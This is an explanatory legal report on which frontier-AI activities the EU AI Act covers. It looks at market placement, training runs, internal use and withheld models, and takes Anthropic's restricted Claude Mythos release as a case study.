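# What the EU AI Act Does Not Reach in Frontier AI: Training, Internal Use, Military Use and Published Weights

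## What does the AI Act regulate, and when do its duties begin?

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. It covers AI ranging from software that sorts job applications to the large models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act, postponing some deadlines and lightening some obligations.

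"Frontier AI" usually means the most capable current general-purpose models. Developers train and test these models for months before selling access to them, and their own staff may use the models during that time. Most of the Act's duties begin when a model, or a product built on it, reaches the European market. The Act's coverage of frontier AI therefore depends heavily on when that happens.

### A law about products

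According to *Article 1* in the European Commission's edition, the Act is meant to improve the EU's internal market and promote trustworthy AI while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. It sets common rules for placing AI systems on the market, putting them into service and using them.

These phrases come from EU product-safety law, which covers goods such as machinery and medical devices. Before selling a product, a manufacturer must show that it meets the legal requirements (a procedure called conformity assessment) and then put the CE mark on it. Market surveillance authorities in the member states check goods on sale and can have them withdrawn or recalled. The AI Act adopts this system, including its roles for importers and distributors. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) refer developers to the Blue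 Guide, the Commission's general manual on product rules, for the meaning of "placing on the market".

Product law applies from when a product is supplied. A manufacturer's internal work is relevant mainly because it affects that product. Nuclear licensing, by contrast, requires an operator to get permission before it starts the reactor, whether or not it ever sells any electricity.

The Act's original design also had little to do with frontier models. It sorts AI systems by the risk of their use. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. High-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring carry heavy requirements, while chatbots and deepfakes carry transparency duties. The Act imposes no requirements on the remaining systems. According to the Commission's FAQ, an estimate from the drafting stage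 put these at 85% of all AI systems.

Lee and Chaudhry note in *Obligations for general-purpose AI models* that the Commission's first proposal, in April 2021, did not mention general-purpose AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The adopted Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, Chapter V, which contains the duties that matter most for frontier developers.

### Systems, models and systemic risk

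*Article 3*, in the European Commission's edition, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. A model is one component of a system, which also needs other parts, such as a user interface. A file of trained parameters on a server is a model, and the chatbot that a company builds around it is a system. The distinction matters because the Act sets separate conditions for when its duties apply to each.

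A GPAI model is one that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different downstream products. The definition excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market.

Since "significant generality" is hard to measure, the Commission's guidelines set an indicative test, which presumes that a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, or arithmetic steps) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Training compute is a convenient measure because it is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of training examples. Some models that meet the test are not general-purpose, and some that fail it are. For example, a model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose,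 even if its training took 10^24 FLOP.

Systemic-risk models are the top class of GPAI models. A model belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because that standard changes as the field advances, the Act adds a test that is easier to apply. It presumes that a model has such capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the indicative figure for an ordinary GPAI model. The European Commission counts compute used for pre-training, fine-tuning and generating non-public synthetic data towards the total, but not compute used for safety evaluations or failed experiments.

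A provider whose model meets the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting it, or of learning that it will. The provider may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, but it must provide the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. Arguing that safeguards have made the model safe will not succeed, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way to manage the risk, not as proof that there is none.

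The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. This matters for models that reach frontier capabilities with less compute. Annex XIII lists the criteria, and the Commission says a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive.

### What Articles 53 and 55 require

Article 53 applies to every provider of a GPAI model. The provider must:

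- keep up-to-date technical documentation, covering training, testing and evaluation results, and give it to the authorities on request;
- supply information to companies that want to build the model into their own AI systems;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respect for rights holders who have opted out of having their works mined;
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

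Article 55 adds four duties for providers of systemic-risk models. They must:

- evaluate the model;
- assess and mitigate the systemic risks it poses;
- track, document and report serious incidents;
- maintain adequate cybersecurity for the model and for the physical infrastructure it runs on.

A provider from outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU before placing a model on the market. Providers that release a model under a free and open licence are exempt from this duty and from the documentation duties, unless the model carries systemic risk.

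Under both articles, a developer must do the work described and be able to show that it did. It does not need a licence or the Commission's approval to begin a training run or release a model.

### Two triggers for systems, one for models

Who owes these duties, and from when, depends on four definitions in the European Commission's *Article 3*.

A **provider** is a person or body that develops an AI system or GPAI model, or has one developed, *and* places it on the market or puts the system into service under its own name. Read literally, this definition does not yet cover a company that has trained a frontier model but has not supplied it to anyone.

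A **deployer** is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. The term applies only to systems, so a model has no deployer under the Act.

**Placing on the market** means making a system or GPAI model available on the Union market for the first time. Making available means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free.

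**Putting into service** means supplying an AI system for first use in the Union, either directly to a deployer or for the supplier's own use. This definition also refers to systems and not models.

Article 2(1)(a) uses these definitions to set the Act's scope. In the text that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 2 Scope*, the Act applies to anyone who places an AI system on the Union market or puts one into service there, but it applies to the provider of a GPAI model only if the provider places the model on the market. A company that builds a high-risk AI system purely for its own use in the EU can therefore come under the rules without selling it. The article contains no equivalent for a model that its developer keeps to itself.

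The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that, under recital 97, a model also counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own AI system and makes that system available or puts it into service. A developer therefore cannot avoid the GPAI duties by selling only a chatbot without separately selling the model inside it.

Article 2(1)(a) applies to providers regardless of where they are based, so a company in San Francisco or Hangzhou owes the same duties as a European one once it supplies its model to customers in the EU.

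### Dates, enforcement and fines

The Act's provisions began to apply at different times, and the Omnibus moved several of the dates.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, scope rules and the first eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of GPAI providers |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission's power to enforce the GPAI duties |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems for non-consensual intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material |
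| 2 August 2027 | End of the transition for GPAI models already on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for sensitive uses such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products |

For the first year, nobody could enforce the duties of general-purpose AI (GPAI) providers. The European Commission held that the duties were still binding from August 2025, and that from August 2026 it would fine providers that had not complied. The longer transition covers only older models, judged by when the provider first placed them on the market, so a model released in 2026 had to comply from its first day.

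The Commission alone enforces Chapter V, through its AI Office. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, require measures to reduce risk and, at the extreme, order a recall from the market. The Omnibus also sets out on-site inspection powers, including entering business premises in the Union and copying records, but these powers apply to the AI Office's supervision of AI *systems*, such as a chatbot that a company builds on its own model.

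Under Article 101, the maximum fine for a GPAI provider is 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies once turnover exceeds 500 million euros, so a company with a turnover of 20 billion euros could be fined up to 600 million. The Act's 7% maximum applies to prohibited practices, not to breaches of the GPAI duties.

### Recitals, guidelines and the Code of Practice

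Several questions about frontier models have no clear answer in the Act's articles, so people look for answers in texts with less authority. It helps to know how much authority each of these texts has.

Recitals are the numbered explanations in a law's preamble. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide, gives the usual position that a recital has no binding force by itself, but courts and regulators use it to interpret the articles. A recital can therefore settle an ambiguity in an article but cannot override the article. The rule about a provider's own model in its own system appears in a recital, so it is persuasive but less secure than it would be in Article 3.

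The GPAI Guidelines rank below the Act itself. The European Commission acknowledges that they do not bind providers and that only the Court of Justice of the EU can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. They still matter in practice because the Commission has announced that it will base its enforcement on them. Few developers will want to bring a test case, but one that disagrees with the Commission's interpretation can dispute it in court.

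The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a set of voluntary commitments that a provider can use to show that it meets Articles 53 and 55. If a provider signs, the Commission focuses on whether the provider keeps to the Code, and may take the commitments into account to lower a fine. A provider that does not sign must show compliance in another way and can expect more requests for information. Signing does not give a provider a legal presumption of compliance. Only harmonised standards, the technical standards that European bodies write for use with EU laws, do that. The Commission could once give a code general validity across the Union by formally approving it, but the EU removed that power in the Omnibus, noting that such codes have "limited legal effect".

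The Omnibus changed little about the Act's scope. In Article 2, it rewrote the paragraphs on certain regulated products and on data-protection law, and added a paragraph to reduce overlap with product legislation. It did not change the market trigger in Article 2(1) or the exclusions for military and national-security use, scientific research, and research and development before release. The definitions of provider, placing on the market and putting into service are also unchanged, so legal analysis of these points from before July 2026 is still usable.

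### The life of one frontier model

A developer outside the EU building a model well above 10^25 FLOP might take it through seven stages. The market trigger normally falls at the fourth, provided at least one early customer is in the EU.

1. **Training.** The developer carries out the large pre-training run and then fine-tunes the result. Nobody outside the company has access, and there has been no supply to any market. The Commission nevertheless regards the model's "lifecycle", over which the Article 55 duties run, as starting with the pre-training run, which makes this stage less simple than it looks.

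2. **Testing.** Staff and outside evaluators probe the model for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at breaking into computer networks. This is still before the trigger.

3. **Internal use.** The developer's engineers start using the model to write code and run experiments, perhaps months before release. The trigger has normally not been reached, although the Commission counts some internal uses as placing on the market.

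4. **Access for selected customers.** A handful of companies receive the model through a programming interface or as a copy on their own servers. If this is the first commercial supply on the Union market, the developer has now placed the model on the market, even if the trial is free.

5. **General release.** The developer opens the model to subscribers and business customers. If all the early customers were outside the EU, the trigger falls here, on the day the model becomes available in Europe.

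6. **Publication of weights.** Some developers let anyone download the trained parameters. For a developer that skipped the two previous stages, the upload itself is normally the trigger. From then on other people hold copies that the developer cannot call back.

7. **Leak.** An intruder or an employee copies the weights without permission. A leak comes last in this list only for convenience: it can happen as soon as there are weights to steal, including before the developer has supplied the model to a single customer.

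## What counts as placing a frontier model on the EU market?

The GPAI duties depend on a developer placing its model on the market. Under Articles 3(9) and 3(10), this means supplying the model for the first time, on the Union market and in the course of a commercial activity. None of these conditions is straightforward to apply to a model that never leaves its developer's servers.

### The parts of the definition

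*The Implementation of the General Product Safety Regulation*, EDANA's manual for makers of nonwoven fabrics, reproduces a Blue Guide passage under which making a product available presupposes an offer or agreement between at least two persons to transfer ownership, possession or some other right. A customer who uses a model through an application programming interface (API) gets neither ownership nor possession, because the customer's software only sends text to the developer's computers and receives text back. Recital 97 of the AI Act addresses this by listing APIs among the ways to place a model on the market, along with software libraries, direct downloads and physical copies.

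The supply must also be the first. Ordinary product law applies this test to each item separately, according to slides on the Blue Guide by DG GROW (2024), the European Commission's internal market department. A manufacturer that sells 10,000 identical drills therefore places 10,000 products on the market. For AI models, the Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model, whether the work happens before or after release. A developer therefore places a model on the market once, and its own later versions from that run count as already on the market. A version that the developer holds back could also count as on the market if another version from the same run is on sale in Europe.

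Whether a model is offered "on the Union market" depends mainly on who receives the offer. For online sales, the Blue Guide's test is whether the seller targets end users in the EU. Baker McKenzie (2023), a law firm, lists delivery to the EU, acceptance of payment from EU customers and use of EU languages as the signs of targeting. Delivery has little relevance to an API, but payment and language are easy to apply. A provider with a German sign-up page that accepts European cards is probably offering its model on the Union market, wherever the servers are.

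The last part, commercial activity, excludes little that a frontier developer does. The UK government's guidance on the EU's general product-safety law, *EU Regulation 2023/988 on General Product Safety*, lists the regularity of supplies, the characteristics of the product and the supplier's intentions as relevant factors. Occasional supplies by charities or hobbyists normally don't count as commercial. By analogy, a company that gives its model away to attract customers or test demand is still acting commercially. The AI Act's definition also expressly includes free supply.

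### The Commission's examples

In its GPAI Guidelines, the European Commission lists events that count as placing a model on the market if they make it available in the Union for the first time:

- access through an API or a cloud computing service;
- release in a software library or package;
- an upload to a public repository for direct download;
- delivery of a physical copy, or copying the model onto a customer's own infrastructure;
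- a chatbot on the web, or a mobile app in an app store, with the model inside.

The list also includes some internal uses of a model, which raise separate problems. The Commission warns that every example needs case-by-case assessment.

A developer that uploads its model's weights to another company's repository is the model's provider, since hosting a model does not make a company its provider. A company that pays another to build a model and then markets it under its own name is the provider. If a consortium develops a model, the provider is usually the consortium's coordinator.

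The chatbot and app examples fall under the rule in recital 97 for providers that use their own model in their own system. The developer must then meet the obligations for models as well as any that apply to the system.

Often one company develops the model and another builds the product. Suppose a developer in California supplies a model to a software firm in Toronto, which builds a legal assistant on it and sells the assistant to law firms in Munich. The Californian company has never dealt with anyone in Europe. The Commission still considers the model placed on the Union market once the assistant goes on sale there, because it wants every GPAI model used in the Union to comply with the Act. Who owes the duties depends on the developer's terms:

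| What the developer did | Provider of the model |
|---|---|
| Supplied the model to a company in the Union | The developer |
| Supplied it outside the Union, and the customer brought a system built on it into the Union | The developer |
| The same, but the developer had clearly and unequivocally excluded the Union | The customer |

A developer that wants to stay outside the Act therefore has to avoid selling in the EU and forbid its customers from bringing the model there in their own products.

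### Selected partners: Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, Anthropic held back a general release and first gave selected organisations access so they could repair their own code. The launch partners listed in its *Project Glasswing* announcement include Apple, Microsoft, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations, which it did not name.

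Most of the definition is easy to apply here. Anthropic supplied the model through its own API and three cloud services. It priced the model at $25 per million input tokens (words or pieces of words) and $125 per million output tokens, and committed up to $100 million in free usage credits. This is commercial supply, even for partners who paid nothing. It is unclear whether any of it took place on the Union market.

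In April there was no public evidence that it had. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* describes POLITICO's interviews with officials at eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe. Only Germany's BSI confirmed it was talking to Anthropic about Mythos, and it had not been able to test the model. Laura Caroli, who helped draft the AI Act, told POLITICO that the EU was on the sidelines because Anthropic had not released the model on the market.

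She was probably right about the position at the time, but the answer could be different if some of the 40 unnamed organisations were European. The named partners also have staff in Europe, and if an engineer in Dublin ran the model on an American employer's code, Anthropic arguably supplied it for use in the Union. The Commission's guidelines do not cover that case. Server location would not settle the question either. AWS's *Claude Mythos Preview* documentation lists a single American region, in Northern Virginia, but customers can send requests there from anywhere the provider allows.

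On 2 June, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations, which made it much harder to argue that Mythos was outside the Act. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that these organisations are in more than 15 countries. The countries include France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Belgium and Sweden, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*.

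Under the Act's wording, one EU customer is enough for a model to count as placed on the market. The definition sets no minimum number of customers and makes no exception for previews or invitation-only releases, and the Commission's own example of copying a model onto "a customer's own infrastructure" involves a single customer. It remains uncertain when the first European organisation got access. New partners first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Later in June, the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its Mythos and Fable models but had lifted the restriction by the time of a European Parliament hearing on 14 July, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

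Anthropic could argue that a "research preview" is still testing and so falls under the pre-market exclusion. The law firm CMS, in *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, thinks this argument would likely work. That seems doubtful once European customers are involved, because the exclusion ends when the developer places the model on the market. Although the product was called a preview, Glasswing's partners were using it for real work at a published price, and by June they had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws.

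Anthropic's public products could also bring its restricted model under the Act. Quartz (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released publicly in June, runs on the same foundation as the restricted Mythos 5, with added classifiers that block dangerous outputs. If both come from one pre-training run, they are a single model under the Commission's broad reading, and selling Fable 5 in Europe would have placed that model on the EU market. The AI Office could then ask about the risks of the version without the classifiers, even if no European customer had it. However, the Commission's reading is not binding, and a court might not accept such a broad definition of "model".

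#### What the Commission claimed, and what it got

The Commission never publicly settled on the view that Anthropic had placed Mythos on the market. In April its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, relied on the Code of Practice, which Anthropic had signed. He told reporters, as quoted in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Briefs EU Regulators on Mythos Cybersecurity Concerns*, that the Code obliges Anthropic to assess and mitigate risks from a service that "may or may not be offered in Europe". The Code is a weak basis for enforcement because it is voluntary, and Articles 53 and 55, which it helps providers to meet, apply only to providers that place a model on the market. If Anthropic had not done so, breaking its commitments under the Code would not by itself breach the Act.

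The director of the AI Office, Lucilla Sioli, was more cautious. LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that she told members of the European Parliament on 6 May that Anthropic would come under her office's jurisdiction from 2 August in order to operate in the EU. She hoped that it would keep to the Code "if and when" it released Mythos to the general public. But a restricted sale in the Union would meet the legal test, which does not require a general release.

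EU authorities gained access through negotiation. In late May, Anthropic proposed giving access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Months of talks about the type and scope of access followed, complicated by the American restrictions. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports that the Commission confirmed on 10 September that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. The Commission had by then held its enforcement powers for more than a month. Regnier credited "constructive engagement" with the company for the access, which did not include the newer Mythos 5.1.

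The EU wanted access to Mythos for European companies as well as for its own agencies, according to TechRadar's *EU to talk with Anthropic over access to Mythos AI Model*. Company access would have strengthened the EU's legal position, because the Act would have applied once the first European bank received the model commercially. OpenAI did give European businesses access to its own cyber model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, along with governments and the AI Office, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*.

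A developer that wants a limited release to stay outside the Act should admit no EU organisation and stop multinational partners from using the model in their European offices. That would conflict with the purpose of a programme like Glasswing, through which Anthropic wants to secure software that the whole world relies on. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations will need access to the most advanced cyber tools, and excluding Europe would leave flaws in European power grids, hospitals and banks for someone else to find. Staying outside the Act may also gain the developer little, because the Act would not force it to open the model to everyone. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* treats staged access for vetted users as the sort of risk mitigation that the Code recommends.

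The argument over previews matters less for later versions. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* announcement offers the model to vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists, who can apply for access, at prices from $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. A sale to one approved applicant in the Union would be a commercial supply there.

### Models withheld from Europe

A developer can keep a model out of the EU by technical means, by contract, or both. Geoblocking rejects connections that appear to come from EU addresses. Licence terms matter more for downloadable models, because anyone who has the file can run it without connecting to the developer.

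Meta released Llama 4, a family of open-weight models, in April 2025. Under its use policy, Meta does not license the models to individuals domiciled in the EU or to companies with their principal place of business there, except as end users of products that contain the models. A Canadian company may therefore build Llama 4 into an app and sell the app to people in France.

Because of that exception, Meta probably can't use the licence to avoid the Act. The European Commission accepts an exclusion only if it covers distribution and use on the Union market, including integration into AI systems intended for that market. Meta excluded European developers but allowed Europeans to use other companies' products that contain the model. Under the Commission's approach, Meta would be the provider of the model inside the Canadian app. A complete exclusion would have to bind the Canadian company too.

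If the developer excludes the Union completely, responsibility moves to whoever brings the model in, even if they don't sell it. A Dutch hospital that breached the licence by building the model into a tool for its own doctors and putting that tool into service would become the model's provider.

The hospital would struggle to do this, because only the original developer is likely to have the information on training that Article 53 requires. For a systemic-risk model, the hospital would owe the Article 55 duties too. When a company substantially modifies someone else's model, recital 109 limits its duties to the modification, but the Commission offers no similar limit to a company that merely brings in an excluded model. In practice the rule works mostly as a deterrent, because a careful European business will choose another model.

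The rule is also open to legal challenge, because it gives a provider's duties to an organisation that does not fit the definition of one. Under Article 3(3), a provider must have developed the model or had it developed, and the hospital did neither. If the Court of Justice rejected the Commission's interpretation, people could be using an excluded model in the Union without anyone owing the GPAI duties for it.

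A developer also has to exclude European users before a commercial launch. If it blocks them only afterwards, it has already placed the model on the market, and withdrawing the model does not undo that. The Commission treats the model as the same one throughout its development, availability and use. It does not specify how a developer should express a "clear and unequivocal" exclusion, so a prudent developer would use both contract terms and geoblocking. If a user in the Union disguises their location to get past both, the developer has probably not supplied the model to that user on the Union market, though the guidelines do not discuss such cases.

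A provider that completely excludes Europe loses its European revenue and also makes its model less useful to customers elsewhere. An American or Japanese software company usually wants to sell the same product everywhere, including Europe. For open-weight models, a licence that shuts out Europeans would also fail the Act's test for the open-source exemptions.

### Sold elsewhere, with effects in Europe

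Suppose a developer sells a model only in the United States and blocks all access from the Union, but an American customer uses it to break into the network of a Spanish electricity company. CMS considers it unclear whether hacking software systems in the EU would bring a geoblocked model within the Act. The doubt arises from a separate rule on AI systems whose output is used in the Union. The definition of placing a model on the market does not support coverage, because it depends on where the developer supplies the model, not where the damage occurs.

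The Act's definition of systemic risk only determines which models carry the heavier duties. It covers risks with a significant impact on the Union market, including through foreseeable harm to public security, but it does not turn a developer with no supply in the Union into a provider. The Commission could use its power to designate the American model as carrying systemic risk, but Article 55 would still apply only to a provider.

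Harmless effects can reach Europe in the same way. If an American company uses Mythos to find flaws in its operating system and then sells the repaired version in Europe, European customers benefit from the model's work. But the Commission's rule on downstream integration does not apply, because the operating system does not contain the model. The rule would be more likely to apply if the company built the model itself into the operating system as an assistant.

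CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, argues that Europe does not need a new law to deal with models like Mythos, because the systemic-risk provisions already reach developers outside the EU that place a model on the European market. This is true of developers that want European customers, but a developer willing to forgo those customers can avoid the provisions by keeping its model off the European market. That would not protect a Spanish electricity company from people who use the model elsewhere.

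## Can the Act reach a training run before release?

A developer halfway through training a frontier model has not yet supplied it to anyone, so it would owe no duties if they began only when a model was placed on the market. But the Act also requires developers to notify the Commission of very large models, and the Commission expects that notice around the time training begins. These positions are hard to reconcile, and the Act has no article that resolves the conflict.

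### Provisions that leave training out

Under Article 2(8), as reproduced by the law firm activemind.legal, the Act does not apply to "any research, testing or development activity" on AI systems or models before they reach the market or go into service. A further sentence deals with testing in real-world conditions. Training is development in the ordinary sense of the word, and this pre-market exclusion has no size limit. It covers a student's experiment as well as a run at the 10^25 FLOP threshold, which the European Commission has estimated to cost tens of millions of euros.

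*Recital 25*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, states that, as well as scientific research, the Act should not apply to "product-oriented research, testing and development activity" before release. The exclusion therefore covers companies training models to sell, not only universities. The recital also requires all research and development to respect ethical standards and other applicable Union law, so a developer can still break data-protection law, for example, during training.

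The definition of a GPAI model in Article 3(63) excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market", and recital 97 repeats the exception. The Act classifies only GPAI models as carrying systemic risk, so if a model in training is not yet a GPAI model, it can't be a systemic-risk model, however much compute it has used.

Article 2(8) excludes the development activity, so the Commission would gain little by arguing that the carve-out doesn't cover a half-trained model. That argument would rely on the carve-out's awkward wording, since a half-trained model is the object of development and not obviously something a developer is "using for" development.

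Article 1 supports the same reading. In the unofficial copy of the Act in AGORA's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), it describes the rules on GPAI models as rules for placing them on the market. Under Article 3(3), a developer becomes a provider only by placing its model on the market. A developer that wants to keep a run outside the Act therefore needs to win only one of three arguments: that the activity is excluded, that the model is not yet a GPAI model, or that the developer is not yet a provider.

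### Duties that assume training is covered

The best evidence that the Act can reach a training run before release is the duty to notify. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the two-week notification period starts when a model meets the condition for high-impact capabilities "or it becomes known that it will be met". Recital 112 explains that developers can tell before training ends whether a model will pass the threshold, because they plan training and allocate computing power in advance.

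If the Act applied only from release, those words would have almost no effect. A frontier model normally passes 10^25 FLOP well before it goes on sale, so they would matter only for a model that was released below the threshold and then trained further by its provider. EU courts generally avoid interpretations that leave a provision without practical effect, which makes this a serious argument.

Article 55(1)(b) requires providers of systemic-risk models to assess and mitigate risks that may stem from a model's "development", as well as from its release and use. No other systemic-risk duty expressly mentions development. But the duty applies only to providers, and a sceptic could read it as covering only training that continues after release, or risks that a provider should trace back to training when it assesses the finished model.

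The duties in Article 53 are mixed evidence on whether the Act reaches training before release. The European Commission cites the duty to document training and testing as relating to the development phase. But a developer that kept good records can write that documentation just before release, so the duty could apply even if the Act excluded training completely. The copyright policy is harder to postpone, because a policy adopted after training comes too late for rights holders who have opted out.

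The GPAI Guidelines go furthest in applying the Act before release. In them, the European Commission treats a model's life cycle as starting with the large pre-training run, the main run on a large body of data that builds the model's general capabilities. Smaller experimental runs beforehand don't count. From the start of the large run, the provider must assess and mitigate systemic risk continuously, with more thorough checks at regular intervals and before key decisions. The Commission bases the idea of a life cycle on recitals 114 and 115.

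The Code of Practice is more concrete. Recital (a) of its Safety and Security chapter and Measure 1.2 commit signatories to assessing risk throughout the model's life cycle, and under Measure 4.2 they proceed with development only if they judge the risks acceptable. A developer that takes this seriously would check its model during the training run and stop if it found the risks unacceptable. Most of the relevant providers have signed, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. But the Code is voluntary, so these commitments are poor evidence of what the Act itself requires.

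The Commission noticed the conflict early. Its Q&A on GPAI models acknowledged that Article 2(8) excludes development "as a general matter", but listed the duties that still concern the development phase and promised further clarification. The Guidelines that followed in July 2025 defined the life cycle but did not discuss Article 2(8). They quoted the exception in Article 3(63) in full without explaining how a model still in training can be a GPAI model.

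### Notification for a 90-day run

The practical difference between the interpretations is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose a developer plans a model with 200 billion parameters and will train it on 15 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb counts six floating-point operations per parameter per token, two to run the model forward and four to work out how to adjust it:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP

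If the run proceeds steadily for 90 days, it uses 2 × 10^23 FLOP a day. It passes the indicative figure for a GPAI model (10^23) after twelve hours and the systemic-risk threshold (10^25) after 50 days.

The European Commission wants developers to estimate their compute before starting the large run. Suppose this developer finishes its estimate a week before the run begins and starts selling the model in the EU on day 210, four months after training ends.

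| Interpretation | Two weeks start | Notification due | Progress of the run by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer must notify once it knows the model will pass the threshold | Day −7 | Day 7 | 8% |
| The developer must notify once the model has passed the threshold | Day 50 | Day 64 | 71% |
| The Act does not apply before release | Day 210 | Day 224 | Finished 134 days earlier |

Waiting until day 50 is hard to defend here. A developer that has reserved the chips for a run of 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP knows that the run will cross the threshold of 10^25, and the notification period under Article 52 starts when that becomes known. The Commission asks only that estimates be accurate to within 30%, which gives a range of about 1.3 to 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, all of it above the threshold.

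Runs estimated just below the threshold are less clear-cut. If the estimate is 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP, the true figure at the top of the margin of error would be about 1.1 × 10^25. The Commission expects a developer in this position to keep monitoring its actual and planned compute, including after the main run. Fine-tuning can take a model over the threshold, particularly if the developer generates private training data for it. If the developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts.

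Plans also change during training. Suppose the developer had planned to stop on day 40, at 8 × 10^24 FLOP, but decided on day 35 to continue to 1.2 × 10^25. On the Commission's interpretation, the two weeks would start with that decision, so notification would be due on day 49, a day before the model reached the threshold.

#### What the AI Office would learn

For an early notification, the Commission asks in particular for the compute estimate, to two significant figures, and a description of how the developer arrived at it. So on day 7 the AI Office would know that a named company was training a model with about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The notification need not cover what the model can do, which safety tests the developer has planned or when the developer hopes to release it.

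The Office would learn more from a developer that disputed the classification. A developer arguing that its model won't match the most advanced ones should submit its actual or forecast benchmark results. The Commission also strongly advises it to describe the model's architecture, training data, expected use of tools and anything else that bears on capabilities. A developer that accepts the classification can send just the compute figure at first and the rest later.

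The public might learn nothing about an unannounced training run. The Commission must publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, but Article 52 also requires it to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. A company could reasonably argue that the run is both.

Notification also does not settle when the heavier duties start. The European Commission says they apply once a model has high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes from day 50 in the example. But under the Guidelines, risk assessment should cover the model's entire life cycle, which began on day 0. For the first seven weeks, the model would have been notified but would not yet officially be a systemic-risk model, unless it was already as capable as the best models. A careful developer would assess risk from day 0, but one that waited until day 50 could cite the Commission's explanation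 in its defence.

### Duties before release, enforcement after it

One interpretation gives both groups of provisions some effect. Under it, the duties that concern training bind only a developer that later places the model on the EU market, and the Commission can enforce them mainly after that happens.

Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, takes a similar approach to the Act's scope provisions, arguing that Articles 2(1), 2(6) and 2(8) can complement each other when read with the definitions. He writes mainly about companies' internal use of their own models, and calls the Act's application there an open question.

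The recitals support the compromise. Recitals 25 and 97 both exclude development before release but add that the exclusion does not affect the obligation to comply when the work leads to something on the market. The European Commission's wording is also consistent with it. In its Q&A, the Commission refers to models "intended for" the market, and in its FAQ on the Guidelines it asks for notification of systemic-risk models "to be placed on the EU market".

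The Commission applied this approach in August 2025, when the GPAI duties took effect. It expected companies to notify it within two weeks, by 16 August, of systemic-risk models they had trained, were training or planned to train. The request covered only models that a company meant to place on the market after 2 August, not training in general.

In the 90-day example, the developer should notify the Commission by day 7. If it doesn't, the Commission has no clear power to penalise it at that point. On day 210 the developer sells the model in Europe and becomes its provider. The Commission can then request its records, ask why it didn't notify and demand the risk assessments it should have made along the way. A company that expects to sell in Europe therefore has a reason to comply from the start, because it can't produce contemporaneous test results later.

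This interpretation has two weaknesses. The more basic one is the wording of Article 2(8), which excludes activity "prior to" release. Training done in March is still prior to a September release, even when someone looks back on it in October, so on a strict reading the Act never applies to it. The Commission can answer that a duty to send a notification doesn't regulate the training itself, because the developer can go on training however it likes. That answer works well for notification and documentation, but much less well for a duty to mitigate risks during the run, which might require the developer to change the training or stop it.

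The other weakness concerns fines. A company fined for staying silent on day 7 would object that it was not yet a provider, and EU law requires penalties to have a clear legal basis. The Commission could avoid most of this dispute by fining the company for its continued silence after day 210, when it undoubtedly was a provider. Its case would be weaker if the company had notified it on the day of release and the Commission's only complaint was that the notice should have come seven months earlier.

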